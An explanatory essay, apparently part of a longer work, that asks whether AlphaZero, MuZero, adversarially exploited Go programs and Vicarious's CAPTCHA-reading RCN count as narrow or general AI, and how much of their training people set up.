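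AlphaZero plays three games, but Silver and colleagues trained "a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game". Each network started from random parameters, so the chess network gained nothing from what the Go network had learned. The trained Go network also couldn't process a chess position without modification, because its input is a 19 × 19 grid with 17 numbers per point and its output covers 362 possible moves. The chess network takes an 8 × 8 grid with 119 numbers per square, and its output covers 4,672 moves.

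Within weeks of AlphaGo Zero's announcement, Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, praised the program for learning purely from self-play but called it "still an example of narrow AI" in ASU Now's *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game* (2017).

The training method is broader. Silver and colleagues used the same learning rule, type of network and hyperparameters for the three games, except that they scaled the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They also had to supply each game's rules and a suitable way to represent its board and moves.

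In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander makes a useful distinction between the learning algorithm that a Go-playing AI starts out as and the Go-playing algorithm it becomes. People who call algorithms stupid and narrow are usually thinking of the finished product. Alexander says the learning algorithm is "not infinitely narrow", since it can learn other board games, but "not infinitely general either", since it could not learn to invent rockets. Rocket design isn't a game that an algorithm can play millions of times against a copy of itself to see who wins. Alexander therefore distrusts the division between narrow and general AI, and expects learning algorithms to become gradually more general. But his claim that AlphaZero can learn "any board game you throw at it" is too strong, because many board games have dice, hidden cards or more than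 two players.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had drawn a similar distinction the day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol began. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), he wrote that the field had so far mostly demonstrated "general approaches for building narrow systems" rather than general approaches for building general systems. He argued that progress on one does not imply much progress on the other. Among other things, a general system would need transfer, the ability to use what it learns in one task to help with another.

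Brundage also said he would think more highly of the methods if they succeeded by self-play alone and achieved superhuman results in other games. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did both within two years. They are strong evidence that the approach is general, but AlphaZero's three separate networks, one for each game, are exactly what he meant by narrow systems. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) quotes his contrast with approval. The company, which had built a program that reads CAPTCHAs, added that ants are superhuman tunnellers and salmon are superb navigators, yet their brains reveal little about general intelligence.

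The main reason to count AlphaZero as three systems is that, unlike a person who takes up chess after Go, it doesn't keep both skills or use one to help with the other. One could instead judge the learning method, particularly under a definition based on what a system can learn, and count it as a single learner. That learner would still be limited, because it learns only certain games, needs millions of attempts at each, and depends on people to choose the game and describe it in a usable form.

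### Extending the method

As published, AlphaZero's method needs a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The game cannot involve hidden information or chance, and the program must be given the rules. Later programs removed some of these restrictions.

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2019, searches without using the rules of the game. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero learns a substitute for them with three parts. The first turns the board, or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers. The second takes this list and a possible move, and produces a new list and any points the move would earn. The third takes a list and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search can look many moves ahead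 by applying these parts repeatedly, without constructing real board positions.

During training, the program compares its predictions for the next five moves with the moves that the search recommended, the points scored and the eventual result. The lists of numbers don't have to resemble a board, and they can leave out anything that doesn't affect these predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also learned 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console and beat the best earlier program in 42 of them. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, on a scale where random play counts as zero. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that it had no knowledge of the rules. It wasn't told how the games worked, but the environment still listed the legal moves in the current position, enforced the rules and reported the result. MuZero was still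 a method for producing narrow systems, because it was trained separately for each game.

Hidden information is a harder problem, because a good move depends on what each player can work out about the other. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same choice will lose to an opponent who notices. The best strategy is to choose at random, with a probability of one third for each option. A search for the single best move will never find that strategy. Poker players have to bluff for similar reasons, since a player who bets only with good cards reveals when they have them.

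*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by combining self-play with counterfactual regret minimization. After each decision, the program calculates the "regret" for each alternative, which is how much better that alternative would have done. It then favours the options with the most accumulated regret. Suppose a player chooses rock, loses to paper and scores −1. Scissors would have scored +1, so its regret is 2. Paper would have drawn for 0, so its regret is 1. In the next round the player chooses scissors with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3. If both players keep doing this, their average choices approach one third for each option.

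Student of Games (SoG) used this approach for chess, Go, two-player poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose position is usually secret. It beat the strongest openly available poker program by a small but statistically clear margin, after Schmid and colleagues had cut the possible bets from about 20,000 to four or five. In Scotland Yard it won 55% of its games against the best existing program, which examined far more possibilities per move. It played chess and Go very well by human standards, but won only 2 of 400 Go games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suggest that this is "the price of SoG's generality", since its search is less efficient when nothing is hidden. The Go result is a small example of why breadth and performance need to be measured separately.

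### Could the method learn Monopoly?

In November 2017 the columnist Vivek Wadhwa argued that AlphaGo Zero was blurring the line between narrow and general AI, and used Monopoly as an example. A trained Go network can't play Monopoly. It is less certain whether someone could train a new network for it with AlphaZero's method, because the method can't handle several of the game's features as it stands.

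Chance is the easiest of them to deal with. AlphaZero's search assumes that each move leads to one known position, whereas a Monopoly player who rolls two dice can land on any of eleven squares. A search can handle this by weighting each outcome by its probability, so that a roll of seven counts six times as much as a roll of two. Long before AlphaZero, a program called TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon, which uses dice, at master level through self-play. MuZero's original model did not account for chance, but *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, one of the successors cited in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), extended it to do so. Student of Games also deals with chance, since poker depends on the cards each player draws.

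Having more than two players causes a deeper problem. In chess, a single value is enough because whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other. A game with four players needs a value for each, which is easy to add. But two-player games of this kind also have a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Four-player games lack that guarantee, because three players can refuse to trade with the fourth, who may then lose however well she plays. Schmid and colleagues therefore limited Student of Games to two sides, counting the detectives in Scotland Yard as one player.

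Trading makes Monopoly harder still. A trade needs the other player's consent and can benefit both traders at everyone else's expense, so a good trader has to judge what other people want. Self-play may be poor preparation for this, because a program that trades only with copies of itself can learn habits that human players don't share. The number of possible offers is also vast. In *Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Bonjour, Haliem and colleagues (2021) allowed only three prices for offers to buy or sell a property, and when players exchanged properties, both were always valued at market price. Even so, their program had 2,922 possible actions, of which 2,772 were trade offers.

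Their best program won about 92% of its four-player games, where equally good players would win 25% each. But it played against the same three programs it had trained against, all with fixed strategies written by the researchers. The researchers also wrote its rules for buying property and accepting trades. For example, it accepts any trade that gives it another monopoly, and otherwise only trades in which it receives more than it gives. A version that learned to make these decisions itself won only 70%. The result shows that reinforcement learning can work in Monopoly with a good deal of human help, but not that the program could beat good human players or learn the whole game by itself.

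Schmid and colleagues mention Cicero, which learned to play Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals, at a human level. It used a language model to negotiate with the other players. Cicero is also narrow, because its designers relied on knowledge specific to Diplomacy.

Large language models can attempt a trading game without training on it, which no AlphaZero network could do, but they don't necessarily play it well. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tested seven inexpensive language models in a game of auctions, bluffing and bargaining. Two simple hand-written programs did better than most of the models, which often overbid, raised their own bids or started trades when they had no money. Stronger models might have avoided such mistakes. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a conquest game with private negotiations.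 The models were more reliable partners than people but bargained less hard, accepting 68% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56% for people. Better instructions raised their win rate from 22% to 33%.

AlphaZero's method as published therefore can't handle Monopoly, but self-play could in principle, because a computer can simulate the game with little computation and the rules determine who has won. If someone adapted the method and produced a superhuman Monopoly player, that would show that the method had become broader, but the player itself would be as narrow as AlphaZero's chess network.

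### Losing to bad players

Superhuman Go programs also have surprising weaknesses within Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, over thousands of games against it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, with less than 14% as much training computation as KataGo used. Yet it plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

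In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo fails to defend until it is too late. More search helps KataGo only somewhat, as the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts can learn this strategy and use it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs.

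*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. This protected it against the original adversary, but a retrained one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions per move. Another adversary used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

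Tseng and colleagues also ran a nine-round arms race in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The final version of KataGo could beat all but the last of these adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation, then won 81% of its games against this version at a moderate level of search. It won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions, so the defence did make attacks harder. The last defence replaced KataGo's network, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches, with a type that can relate distant points directly. The resulting program played at the level of top professionals but still lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

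Novices can easily learn to defend against the ring, so these programs have missed something simple about Go. This hardly matters in ordinary games, because nobody plays that way. Majumdar argues that generality depends on the list of tasks. Similarly, within the single game of Go, how good a program is depends on which opponents it meets.

Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem. A program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself, with the same blind spots, may rarely meet positions that expose them. The researchers suggest training against more varied opponents, including ones that look for weaknesses.

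## Why is a program that reads CAPTCHAs called narrow?

In October 2017, Vicarious published the details of a program that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. The program was narrow because it could only recognise shapes in pictures and do a few closely related visual tasks. Calling it narrow needs more defence than calling a Go program such as AlphaGo Zero narrow, because some people thought that reading letters as well as humans do would take general intelligence.

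### What breaking a CAPTCHA proves

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defines one as a program that sets and marks a test that most people can pass and current computer programs can't. One of the paper's examples of why websites need such tests is a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted thousands of times. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

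Von Ahn and colleagues, the inventors of the CAPTCHA, borrowed their argument from cryptography. Cryptographers trust a code if breaking it would mean solving a mathematical problem that experts have been unable to solve, such as factoring a very large number. Von Ahn and colleagues used an unsolved AI problem instead. If any program that passes the test also provides a solution to that problem, nobody can write one without advancing AI. They called this a "win-win situation" because either the test keeps programs out or somebody solves a useful problem.

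A distorted-text CAPTCHA picks an image of a word at random and applies a randomly chosen distortion, and the program has to recover the word. The programmer is allowed to know exactly how the test works, apart from the random choices. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore ruled out tests that rely on a secret, such as a hidden book of passages, because anyone who got hold of the book could pass without improving AI.

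This argument doesn't show that a program that breaks a text CAPTCHA can read other distortions, let alone do anything else. The AI problem behind the CAPTCHA is to read words with that CAPTCHA's distortions, so breaking the test and solving the problem are almost the same thing. Von Ahn and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and called slightly distorted text "a somewhat easy instance" of their problems, since there are only 62 letters and digits to choose from. Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, explained in WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017) that many earlier programs had merely exploited weaknesses in one kind of CAPTCHA, which websites could fix with slight changes.

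### The letter A

Vicarious quotes a much bolder claim from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He quipped that the central problem in AI is to understand the letter A, and said more carefully that a program that handled letterforms as flexibly as people do "would have to possess full-scale artificial intelligence".

In *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, Hofstadter (1982) replied to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written a program that draws letters according to adjustable settings, such as stroke width. Hofstadter argued that no finite set of such "knobs" could produce every possible A and nothing else. He printed 56 capital A's from a catalogue of typefaces. At least one seems to be neither closed at the top nor open at the bottom, so even those features do not seem to define the letter. A programmer can always add a knob for an unusual A after seeing it,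 but a designer will then invent another unusual A. Hofstadter thought that an A consists of roles, such as "crossbar", which very different marks can fill. He also thought that letters partly define one another, because a reader has to know how far an h can change before it becomes a k.

These are good reasons to think that reading letters is harder than it looks, but they don't prove that it takes general intelligence. Hofstadter based the argument on an analogy with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some truths. He called the analogy a metaphor. He also said that no living thing could produce every possible A either, so the argument doesn't separate people from machines.

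*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) sets a more modest "Characters Challenge". People can learn a new character from very few examples, then recognise it, divide it into parts and draw new versions. A standard set of training images, by contrast, has 6,000 for each character. Lake and colleagues thought programs might soon capture most of the structure that people see in characters, and that this would be easier than doing the same for other kinds of objects.

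### How the Recursive Cortical Network works

Vicarious named its program the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) after the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which inspired parts of the design. RCN contains a model of how objects produce images. To read an image, it works backwards, looking for the combination of objects that best explains the image.

*From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) explains the main ideas behind RCN. RCN represents an object's outlines separately from its surfaces, since people can recognise a chair made of ice or a rainbow-coloured banana the first time they see one. The outlines form a hierarchy in which short edges make up larger parts, and those parts make up whole letters. Connections between neighbouring pieces keep an outline continuous when it bends or stretches. Without them, the pieces could drift apart and a jumble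 of strokes might count as an A.

Overlapping letters are hard to read because a small part of the picture can be misleading. Suppose a "u" and an "n" touch. The right side of the "u" and the whole of the "n" may look like an "m", but that reading leaves the left side of the "u" unexplained, whereas "un" accounts for every stroke. RCN compares such explanations across the whole image, so it can recognise and separate the letters in a single process. It can also learn letters individually and then read combinations that were not in its training data.

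### What the results were

With one model, RCN solved more than half of the puzzles in each of four styles, according to Vicarious.

| CAPTCHA style | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA | 66.6% |
| BotDetect | 64.4% |
| Yahoo | 57.4% |
| PayPal | 57.1% |

Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017) reported that people solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs, so RCN was clearly worse than people. Its success rate was still far above the 1% at which a CAPTCHA counts as ineffective. That threshold is low because a program can easily make thousands of attempts.

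Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* noted that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had already achieved higher accuracy than RCN, and that Google and others had retired text CAPTCHAs because computers could solve them after enough examples. A deep-learning network that Vicarious used for comparison reached 89.9% accuracy, slightly above the human rate. But it needed 2.3 million training images, and its accuracy fell sharply when the letters were a little further apart, according to GI-Radar. RCN needed only five undistorted examples of each character for reCAPTCHA, and wider spacing did little to reduce its accuracy.

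The often-repeated figure of 300-fold data efficiency comes from a different test, reading text in photographs of real scenes. The abstract of the *Science* paper *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (2017) reports that RCN outperformed deep neural networks on this test with 1/300 as much training data.

Some press accounts misreported RCN's CAPTCHA results. The 66.6% is the share of whole puzzles it solved, not the share of characters it recognised. RCN was trained on five examples of each character, which one account described as "five training steps". Training usually takes many thousands of steps, so needing only five would be a much more surprising result.

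The accuracy for single characters must have been higher than 66.6%, since one wrong character fails the whole puzzle. Geeks Are Sexy (2017) put it at around 90%, but this is probably too low. If mistakes are independent, 90% accuracy on each character would solve only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of seven-character puzzles. Solving 66.6% of them would take about 94% accuracy on each character. The 90% may come from a separate result for whole puzzles, because Vicarious reported up to 90% when it tuned the model to a single style. The article also wrongly names Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg as the founders of Vicarious, which Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix founded.

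### From a video to a paper

Vicarious had first announced on 28 October 2013, four years before the paper, that it could break CAPTCHAs (Butler, 2013, *Artificial intelligence cracks text CAPTCHA*). The company said in its headline that its AI had passed the "First Turing Test". This was misleading, since Turing's test requires a machine to hold a conversation that a person can't distinguish from a human one. Reading a few distorted letters is much easier, even though CAPTCHA's full name includes "Turing test".

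The evidence in 2013 was a video, and Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* quoted several researchers who had doubts. Yann LeCun, then at New York University, said there were already many impressive brain-inspired vision systems, whose developers had published benchmark results so that others could compare them. Von Ahn had received about 50 claims to have beaten CAPTCHAs over the previous decade and found it hard to tell how much better this one was. Nils Nilsson, a historian of AI who had once taught George, thought it was probably "a pretty good advance" but wanted to know more.

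George replied that writing papers forces researchers to think a year ahead, while Vicarious wanted to plan much further ahead. Phoenix added that the company didn't want to give spammers ideas. Outsiders had no way to check the claim, though these may have been sensible reasons for secrecy. The *Science* paper largely answered the complaint by describing the method and comparing it with others, and Vicarious released a version of the code. Brenden Lake, who had set the Characters Challenge and wasn't involved in RCN, told Axios that the program's own variations on a character showed a grasp of "some important structure". He added that not everybody needs to break CAPTCHAs, unlike recognising objects.

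### Was it narrow?

Scientific American described the 2013 demonstration as narrow AI, like Deep Blue. George disagreed, saying, "If an algorithm solves vision in general, it is not narrow AI". He called CAPTCHAs a stepping stone towards that goal.

RCN was broader than AlphaZero's networks, each of which played only one game. A single RCN model could recognise an object, separate it from its background, work out which parts were hidden, repair a damaged image and draw new versions of a character. George and colleagues emphasise that it needed no separate training for each task. But all of these tasks are about shapes in pictures. RCN could read the letters of the word "fire" in a picture, but it had no information about heat or danger. It also couldn't understand speech, hold a conversation or choose what to do.

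Solving vision in general would be a much greater achievement than reading CAPTCHAs. People often rely on mental pictures to answer questions that aren't about images. George and colleagues give the example of "Sally hammered a nail into the floor". Most people who read this know at once that the nail was vertical. If seeing well requires this sort of common sense, a program that could see everything people see might have to be quite general. That argument is reasonable for a future system, but RCN was nowhere near such a system. Vicarious itself called the work "a small step" and said it was still far from recognising A's as fluidly as people do.

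The method had uses beyond letters. In The Next Web's *How CAPTCHAs could show if an algorithm’s getting closer to AGI* (2020), George said Vicarious was using RCN in robots that picked and packed goods in warehouses. He still described language as something to add later.

George and colleagues point out that the more an algorithm assumes about its tasks, the faster it learns, but the fewer tasks it suits. RCN learns efficiently partly because its designers built in assumptions about outlines and surfaces. These work well for letters and most everyday objects but badly for QR codes, the square patterns of black and white blocks that phones can scan. An ordinary neural network can learn to classify QR codes, but people find them hard to remember or tell apart, perhaps because human vision relies on assumptions similar to RCN's. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, RCN's built-in assumptions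 also make its learning from five examples less impressive.

### Tasks that seem to need general intelligence

General-purpose AI models that accept images can now usually read distorted text like that in the old CAPTCHAs, but specialised programs did so first. The same score can come from a network that reads one style of CAPTCHA, a somewhat broader vision system like RCN, or a model that can also write essays and computer code. Reading CAPTCHAs therefore does not show that a system is generally intelligent, even if every general intelligence could do it.

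A task can seem to need general intelligence because people imagine an open-ended version of it, while the test uses a much simpler one. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Bongard problems, in which a person looks at two sets of six drawings and has to say what distinguishes them, which could be almost anything. In 2018 the researcher Kharagorgiev got a neural network to solve such problems by turning them into a choice from a fixed list of categories. The paper argues that most of the difficulty lay in finding this simpler form, which was the researcher's work rather than the network's. CAPTCHAs similarly replace Hofstadter's question of what makes something an A with the simpler question of which of 62 characters it is.

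Programs that read CAPTCHAs therefore don't refute Hofstadter's claim about full human flexibility, but the claim is hard to test, because someone can always draw a stranger A. In a later and more demanding project, *Letter Spirit*, Hofstadter and McGraw (1993) wanted a program that could take one or a few lowercase letters in an unfamiliar style and design the rest of the alphabet to match. If the crossbar of the "t" is unusually high, for example, the program has to make a comparable change to letters that have no crossbar. Success at this would be better evidence of understanding letters than reading CAPTCHAs is, but a program that did it perfectly might still be unable to do anything else.

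## Did the Go and CAPTCHA systems set up their own training?

The Go and CAPTCHA systems mostly did not set up their own training. AlphaGo Zero produced its own practice games, and a separate program tuned some of its settings, but people decided nearly everything else about its training. Vicarious's CAPTCHA reader, RCN, set up even less of its own training. Vivek Wadhwa's claim that the two systems blurred the line between narrow and general AI depends on the premise that they had worked out how to train themselves.

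### Wadhwa's argument

Wadhwa, then at Carnegie Mellon's engineering school in Silicon Valley, made the argument in a Washington Post column that other newspapers reprinted in early November 2017. One of the reprints is Gulf News' *Artificial Intelligence just got one step closer*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers tell an ordinary narrow system exactly what to learn. For cats and dogs, they need a detailed model of what the system is analysing and a great many labelled examples.
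2. The Go and CAPTCHA systems learned on their own, by "making their own assumptions about what the training model should be" and trying variations until the results were right.
3. These systems therefore blur the line between narrow AI and AGI.

Wadhwa called both systems "clear examples" of narrow AI. To get from the second step to the third, he must also assume that working out one's own training is part of what makes an intelligence general. He never argues for this. But his examples of AGI are film characters such as R2-D2, who can do many things and learned them without help, so he may have thought that breadth and self-teaching go together.

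The first premise describes supervised learning well, but many narrow systems learn in other ways. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, lists earlier programs that used self-play for checkers, backgammon, Scrabble and other games, though people had usually designed the features those programs took as input.

The second premise is ambiguous. "Training model" could mean the internal model that a system has after training. According to ScienceAlert, George told NPR that RCN "builds internal models of the letters" it sees in training. If Wadhwa meant only this, he was right, but the same is true of an ordinary cat-and-dog classifier, since nobody tells it what a dog's ear looks like. Trying variations until the results improve also loosely describes most machine learning. The premise sets these two systems apart from ordinary narrow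 AI only if it means that they worked out their own training setup.

### Who decided what

The AlphaGo Zero paper and a later account of RCN, *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025), let us check whether each system set up any of the eight parts of its own training.

| Part | AlphaGo Zero | RCN |
|---|---|---|
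| Goal | People: win at Go, by learning to predict the search's moves and the winner | People: find the objects that best explain an image |
| Environment | People supplied the rules; the program was its own opponent | None that responds to the program |
| Data | The program: its own games | People: a few clean examples of each character |
| Input format | People: a 19 × 19 grid with the current and recent positions of the stones | People: images |
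| Architecture | People: the network and the tree search | People: a hierarchy of outlines, with a separate model of surfaces |
| Learning rule | People | People |
| Hyperparameters | People for the training; automatic optimisation for the search | People, who could also tune the model to one style of CAPTCHA |
| Evaluation | People designed the test matches, which then ran automatically | People: the share of puzzles solved |

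The data row is the clearest success for Wadhwa. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and Silver and colleagues report that nobody intervened during the run. (Wadhwa's remark that it needed "minimal training data" is true only of human data.)

According to George and colleagues, RCN did learn three things within the structure that people gave it: the pieces of outline that make up objects, the connections that keep an outline continuous, and the settings of the surface model. RCN did not work out that images consist of outlines and surfaces, or that large parts consist of smaller ones.

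### Automatic tuning

The hyperparameters row contains the closest match to Wadhwa's picture of a system trying variations. AlphaGo Zero's search has settings, such as how strongly it favours moves to which the network gives a high probability. An automatic procedure chose these settings, using a network from a preliminary run. Silver and colleagues chose the learning rate and the other training settings to suit a type of network that already worked well in image recognition. Plaat's statement that AlphaGo Zero optimised its hyperparameters this way is slightly too broad, because it is true only of the search settings.

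The procedure is called Bayesian optimisation. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, explain how DeepMind used it on earlier versions of the program:

1. Play 50 games between a version with new settings and a version with fixed settings, and record the win rate.
2. Use all the results so far to estimate the win rate for settings that nobody has tried, and how uncertain each estimate is.
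3. Try the settings with the highest expected improvement over a target, usually the best result so far.
4. Repeat, and finally recommend the settings with the highest estimated win rate.

The expected improvement is the average of max(win rate − target, 0), so results below the target count as zero. Suppose the target is 55%. One candidate will almost certainly win 56% of its games, so its expected improvement is 1 percentage point. Another is equally likely to win 45% or 65%. Its average is only 55%, but its expected improvement is half of 10 points, or 5, so the procedure tries it first. The risk is small because testing a bad candidate uses only 50 games, and a good one can be kept.

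Bayesian optimisation took much less computing time than the team's earlier method, which tested settings one at a time with 1,000 games per value. Testing six settings with five values each that way would have taken 8.3 days on 400 graphics chips. Bayesian optimisation also found values very different from those people had chosen by hand. In two rounds of development before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning the search raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other.

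Even here, people did a lot of the work. They chose the opponent, the measure of success, and which settings to tune, usually between three and ten. In one case, two settings in a formula depended so heavily on each other that they were difficult to tune. The researchers studied a plot of the results, saw that the good versions of the formula gave nearly the same result near move 150, and rewrote the formula around that move.

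The tuning did influence one aspect of AlphaGo Zero's design. AlphaGo had judged positions partly by playing fast games to the end and partly with a neural network. During development, the automatic optimiser gave the network more and more weight, and because of this the team eventually decided to drop the fast games.

### Was AlphaGo Zero a blank slate?

DeepMind's publicity claimed more than the table supports. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program "becomes its own teacher" and learns "tabula rasa" (Latin for "blank slate"). The scientific paper also uses "tabula rasa", and its title claims mastery "without Human Knowledge".

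The methods section of that paper is more careful. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that people would have to replace before the program could learn a different game:

- the rules, including the legal moves and how to score a finished game
- a scoring system suitable for games that stop before the players have settled every boundary
- the 19 × 19 shape of the board
- the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, and that, apart from the points White gets for moving second, neither does swapping the colours

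The psychologist Gary Marcus thought that this was still far from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

| Symbol | Meaning | In AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| a | Innate algorithms | Tree search; the procedure for rotating and reflecting positions |
| r | Innate formats for representing things | The board, the rules and the search tree |
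| k | Innate knowledge | The symmetry of Go |
| e | Experience | Games of self-play |

Together, a, r and k make up the built-in structure. Nobody can put numbers into the formula, but it is a useful checklist. For a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be tiny, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward, so everything else would have to come from e.

Marcus points out that programmers built tree search into AlphaGo Zero, as they had in almost every Go program of the previous decade, so the system did not learn to search a tree of moves itself. They also gave the network layers that recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board, which suits Go because many local patterns work in much the same way in different places. Most of the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors knew Go well, and one, Fan Hui, had been European champion.

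Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's 2015 program that learned Atari video games. The Atari program was closer to a blank slate. Its designers gave it no rules, no tree search, no game-specific tricks for multiplying the data, and no representation of any particular game beyond the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. Marcus assumes that the Atari program could not have mastered Go without changes, and infers that AlphaGo Zero played so well partly because of its extra built-in structure.

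Marcus had no direct evidence for that assumption. He only suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go, failed and not reported it. The AlphaGo Zero paper has better evidence for his conclusion. Silver and colleagues rated players on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The finished program scored 5,185, but its network scored only 3,055 when it picked moves without searching. Even that gap understates how much the search mattered, since the network had learned by imitating it. Two changes to the architecture, using a newer type of network and merging two networks into one, each added about 600 points.

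The disagreement is partly about what counts as human knowledge. Silver and colleagues count only what would have to change for another game, so they exclude tree search, which also works for chess. Marcus counts everything that the program did not learn. Silver and colleagues' standard is reasonable for judging how easily a method carries over to a new game. But Wadhwa's premise is about who set up the training, and Marcus's standard is the right one for that question, because people chose the general-purpose components too.

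Marcus thinks AI needs more built-in structure and did not consider it cheating. At a debate with Yann LeCun in October 2017, he proposed ten candidates, including representations of objects, causality and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate. Marcus describes DeepMind's strategy as "reductive", meaning that it builds a system that works and then removes as much of the built-in structure as possible. He objects that less structure isn't always better, since a baby ibex on a cliff is safer if it doesn't have to learn climbing by falling. He also argues that a small set of built-in parts that is enough for one kind of task may not be enough for others. He expected that even a system for both Atari and board games would need more machinery than either of DeepMind's programs had.

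MuZero later learned both board games and Atari games, but its design only partly supports Marcus's argument. Its designers built in more machinery than the Atari program had, but its search worked without the rules of the game, which Marcus had listed among AlphaGo Zero's innate parts.

### What AlphaZero removed

AlphaZero is an example of the reductive strategy. Silver and colleagues stopped using symmetry, which had supplied eight versions of every training position. They also stopped tuning the search separately for each game and dropped a test that new versions of the network had to pass before generating training games.

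Marcus mentions that the chess experiments didn't use the symmetry tricks, which would have done harm there because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero didn't use them in Go either, and it still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. This weakens his case slightly, because that built-in knowledge was unnecessary.

People still supplied much of the system's setup. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the layout of the board and moves, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum game length. The designers also kept the tree search.

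AlphaZero is an awkward case for Wadhwa. It was a more general method than AlphaGo Zero, since it learned three games, but it did slightly less of its own setup. Its designers reused nearly the same search settings for every game, while AlphaGo Zero had relied on automatic tuning.

### Vicarious argued against blank slates

The CAPTCHA reader, RCN, fits Wadhwa's description even less well. At the time, Vicarious presented it as a departure from the trend of learning from scratch, under the heading "Scaffolding Versus Tabula Rasa". By "scaffolding", the company meant structure that is in place before learning and makes it easier. It was meant to play the role of the structure that evolution has given the human brain.

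In their 2020 paper, George and colleagues list seven features of the brain that they considered when they designed RCN. For example, they chose connections between pieces of outline that imitate connections in the visual cortex between cells that respond to edges in similar directions. They also chose the order in which RCN passes messages between its parts, which imitates the timing of activity in the brain.

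In Wadhwa's favour, the structure was not specific to CAPTCHAs. According to the abstract of *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, RCN separated the characters "without CAPTCHA-specific heuristics", or rules of thumb that work only on those puzzles. This is a good reason to call the method fairly broad, but not to think that RCN designed it.

Wadhwa thus used two systems from opposite sides of a dispute as examples of the same thing. DeepMind was trying to show that a system needs very little at the start, while Vicarious was trying to show that starting with the right structure helps a great deal.

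### Self-play as a curriculum

Wadhwa's argument is strongest on the order in which AlphaGo Zero learned. A teacher normally gives beginners easy problems, then harder ones as they improve. In self-play this happens automatically, because the opponent gets better whenever the learner does. Silver and Hassabis describe a cycle in which a slightly stronger program plays slightly better games, which train a still stronger program. Plaat likewise recommends leaving the choice of training positions to self-play.

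An evenly matched opponent is useful because the results of its games are informative. A beginner who plays only champions loses almost every time, whatever she does, so she can't tell her better moves from her worse ones. The result of an even game carries 1 bit of information, while the result of a game the learner has a 1% chance of winning carries 0.08 bits on average. Two copies of a program are evenly matched whether they play at random or at a superhuman level.

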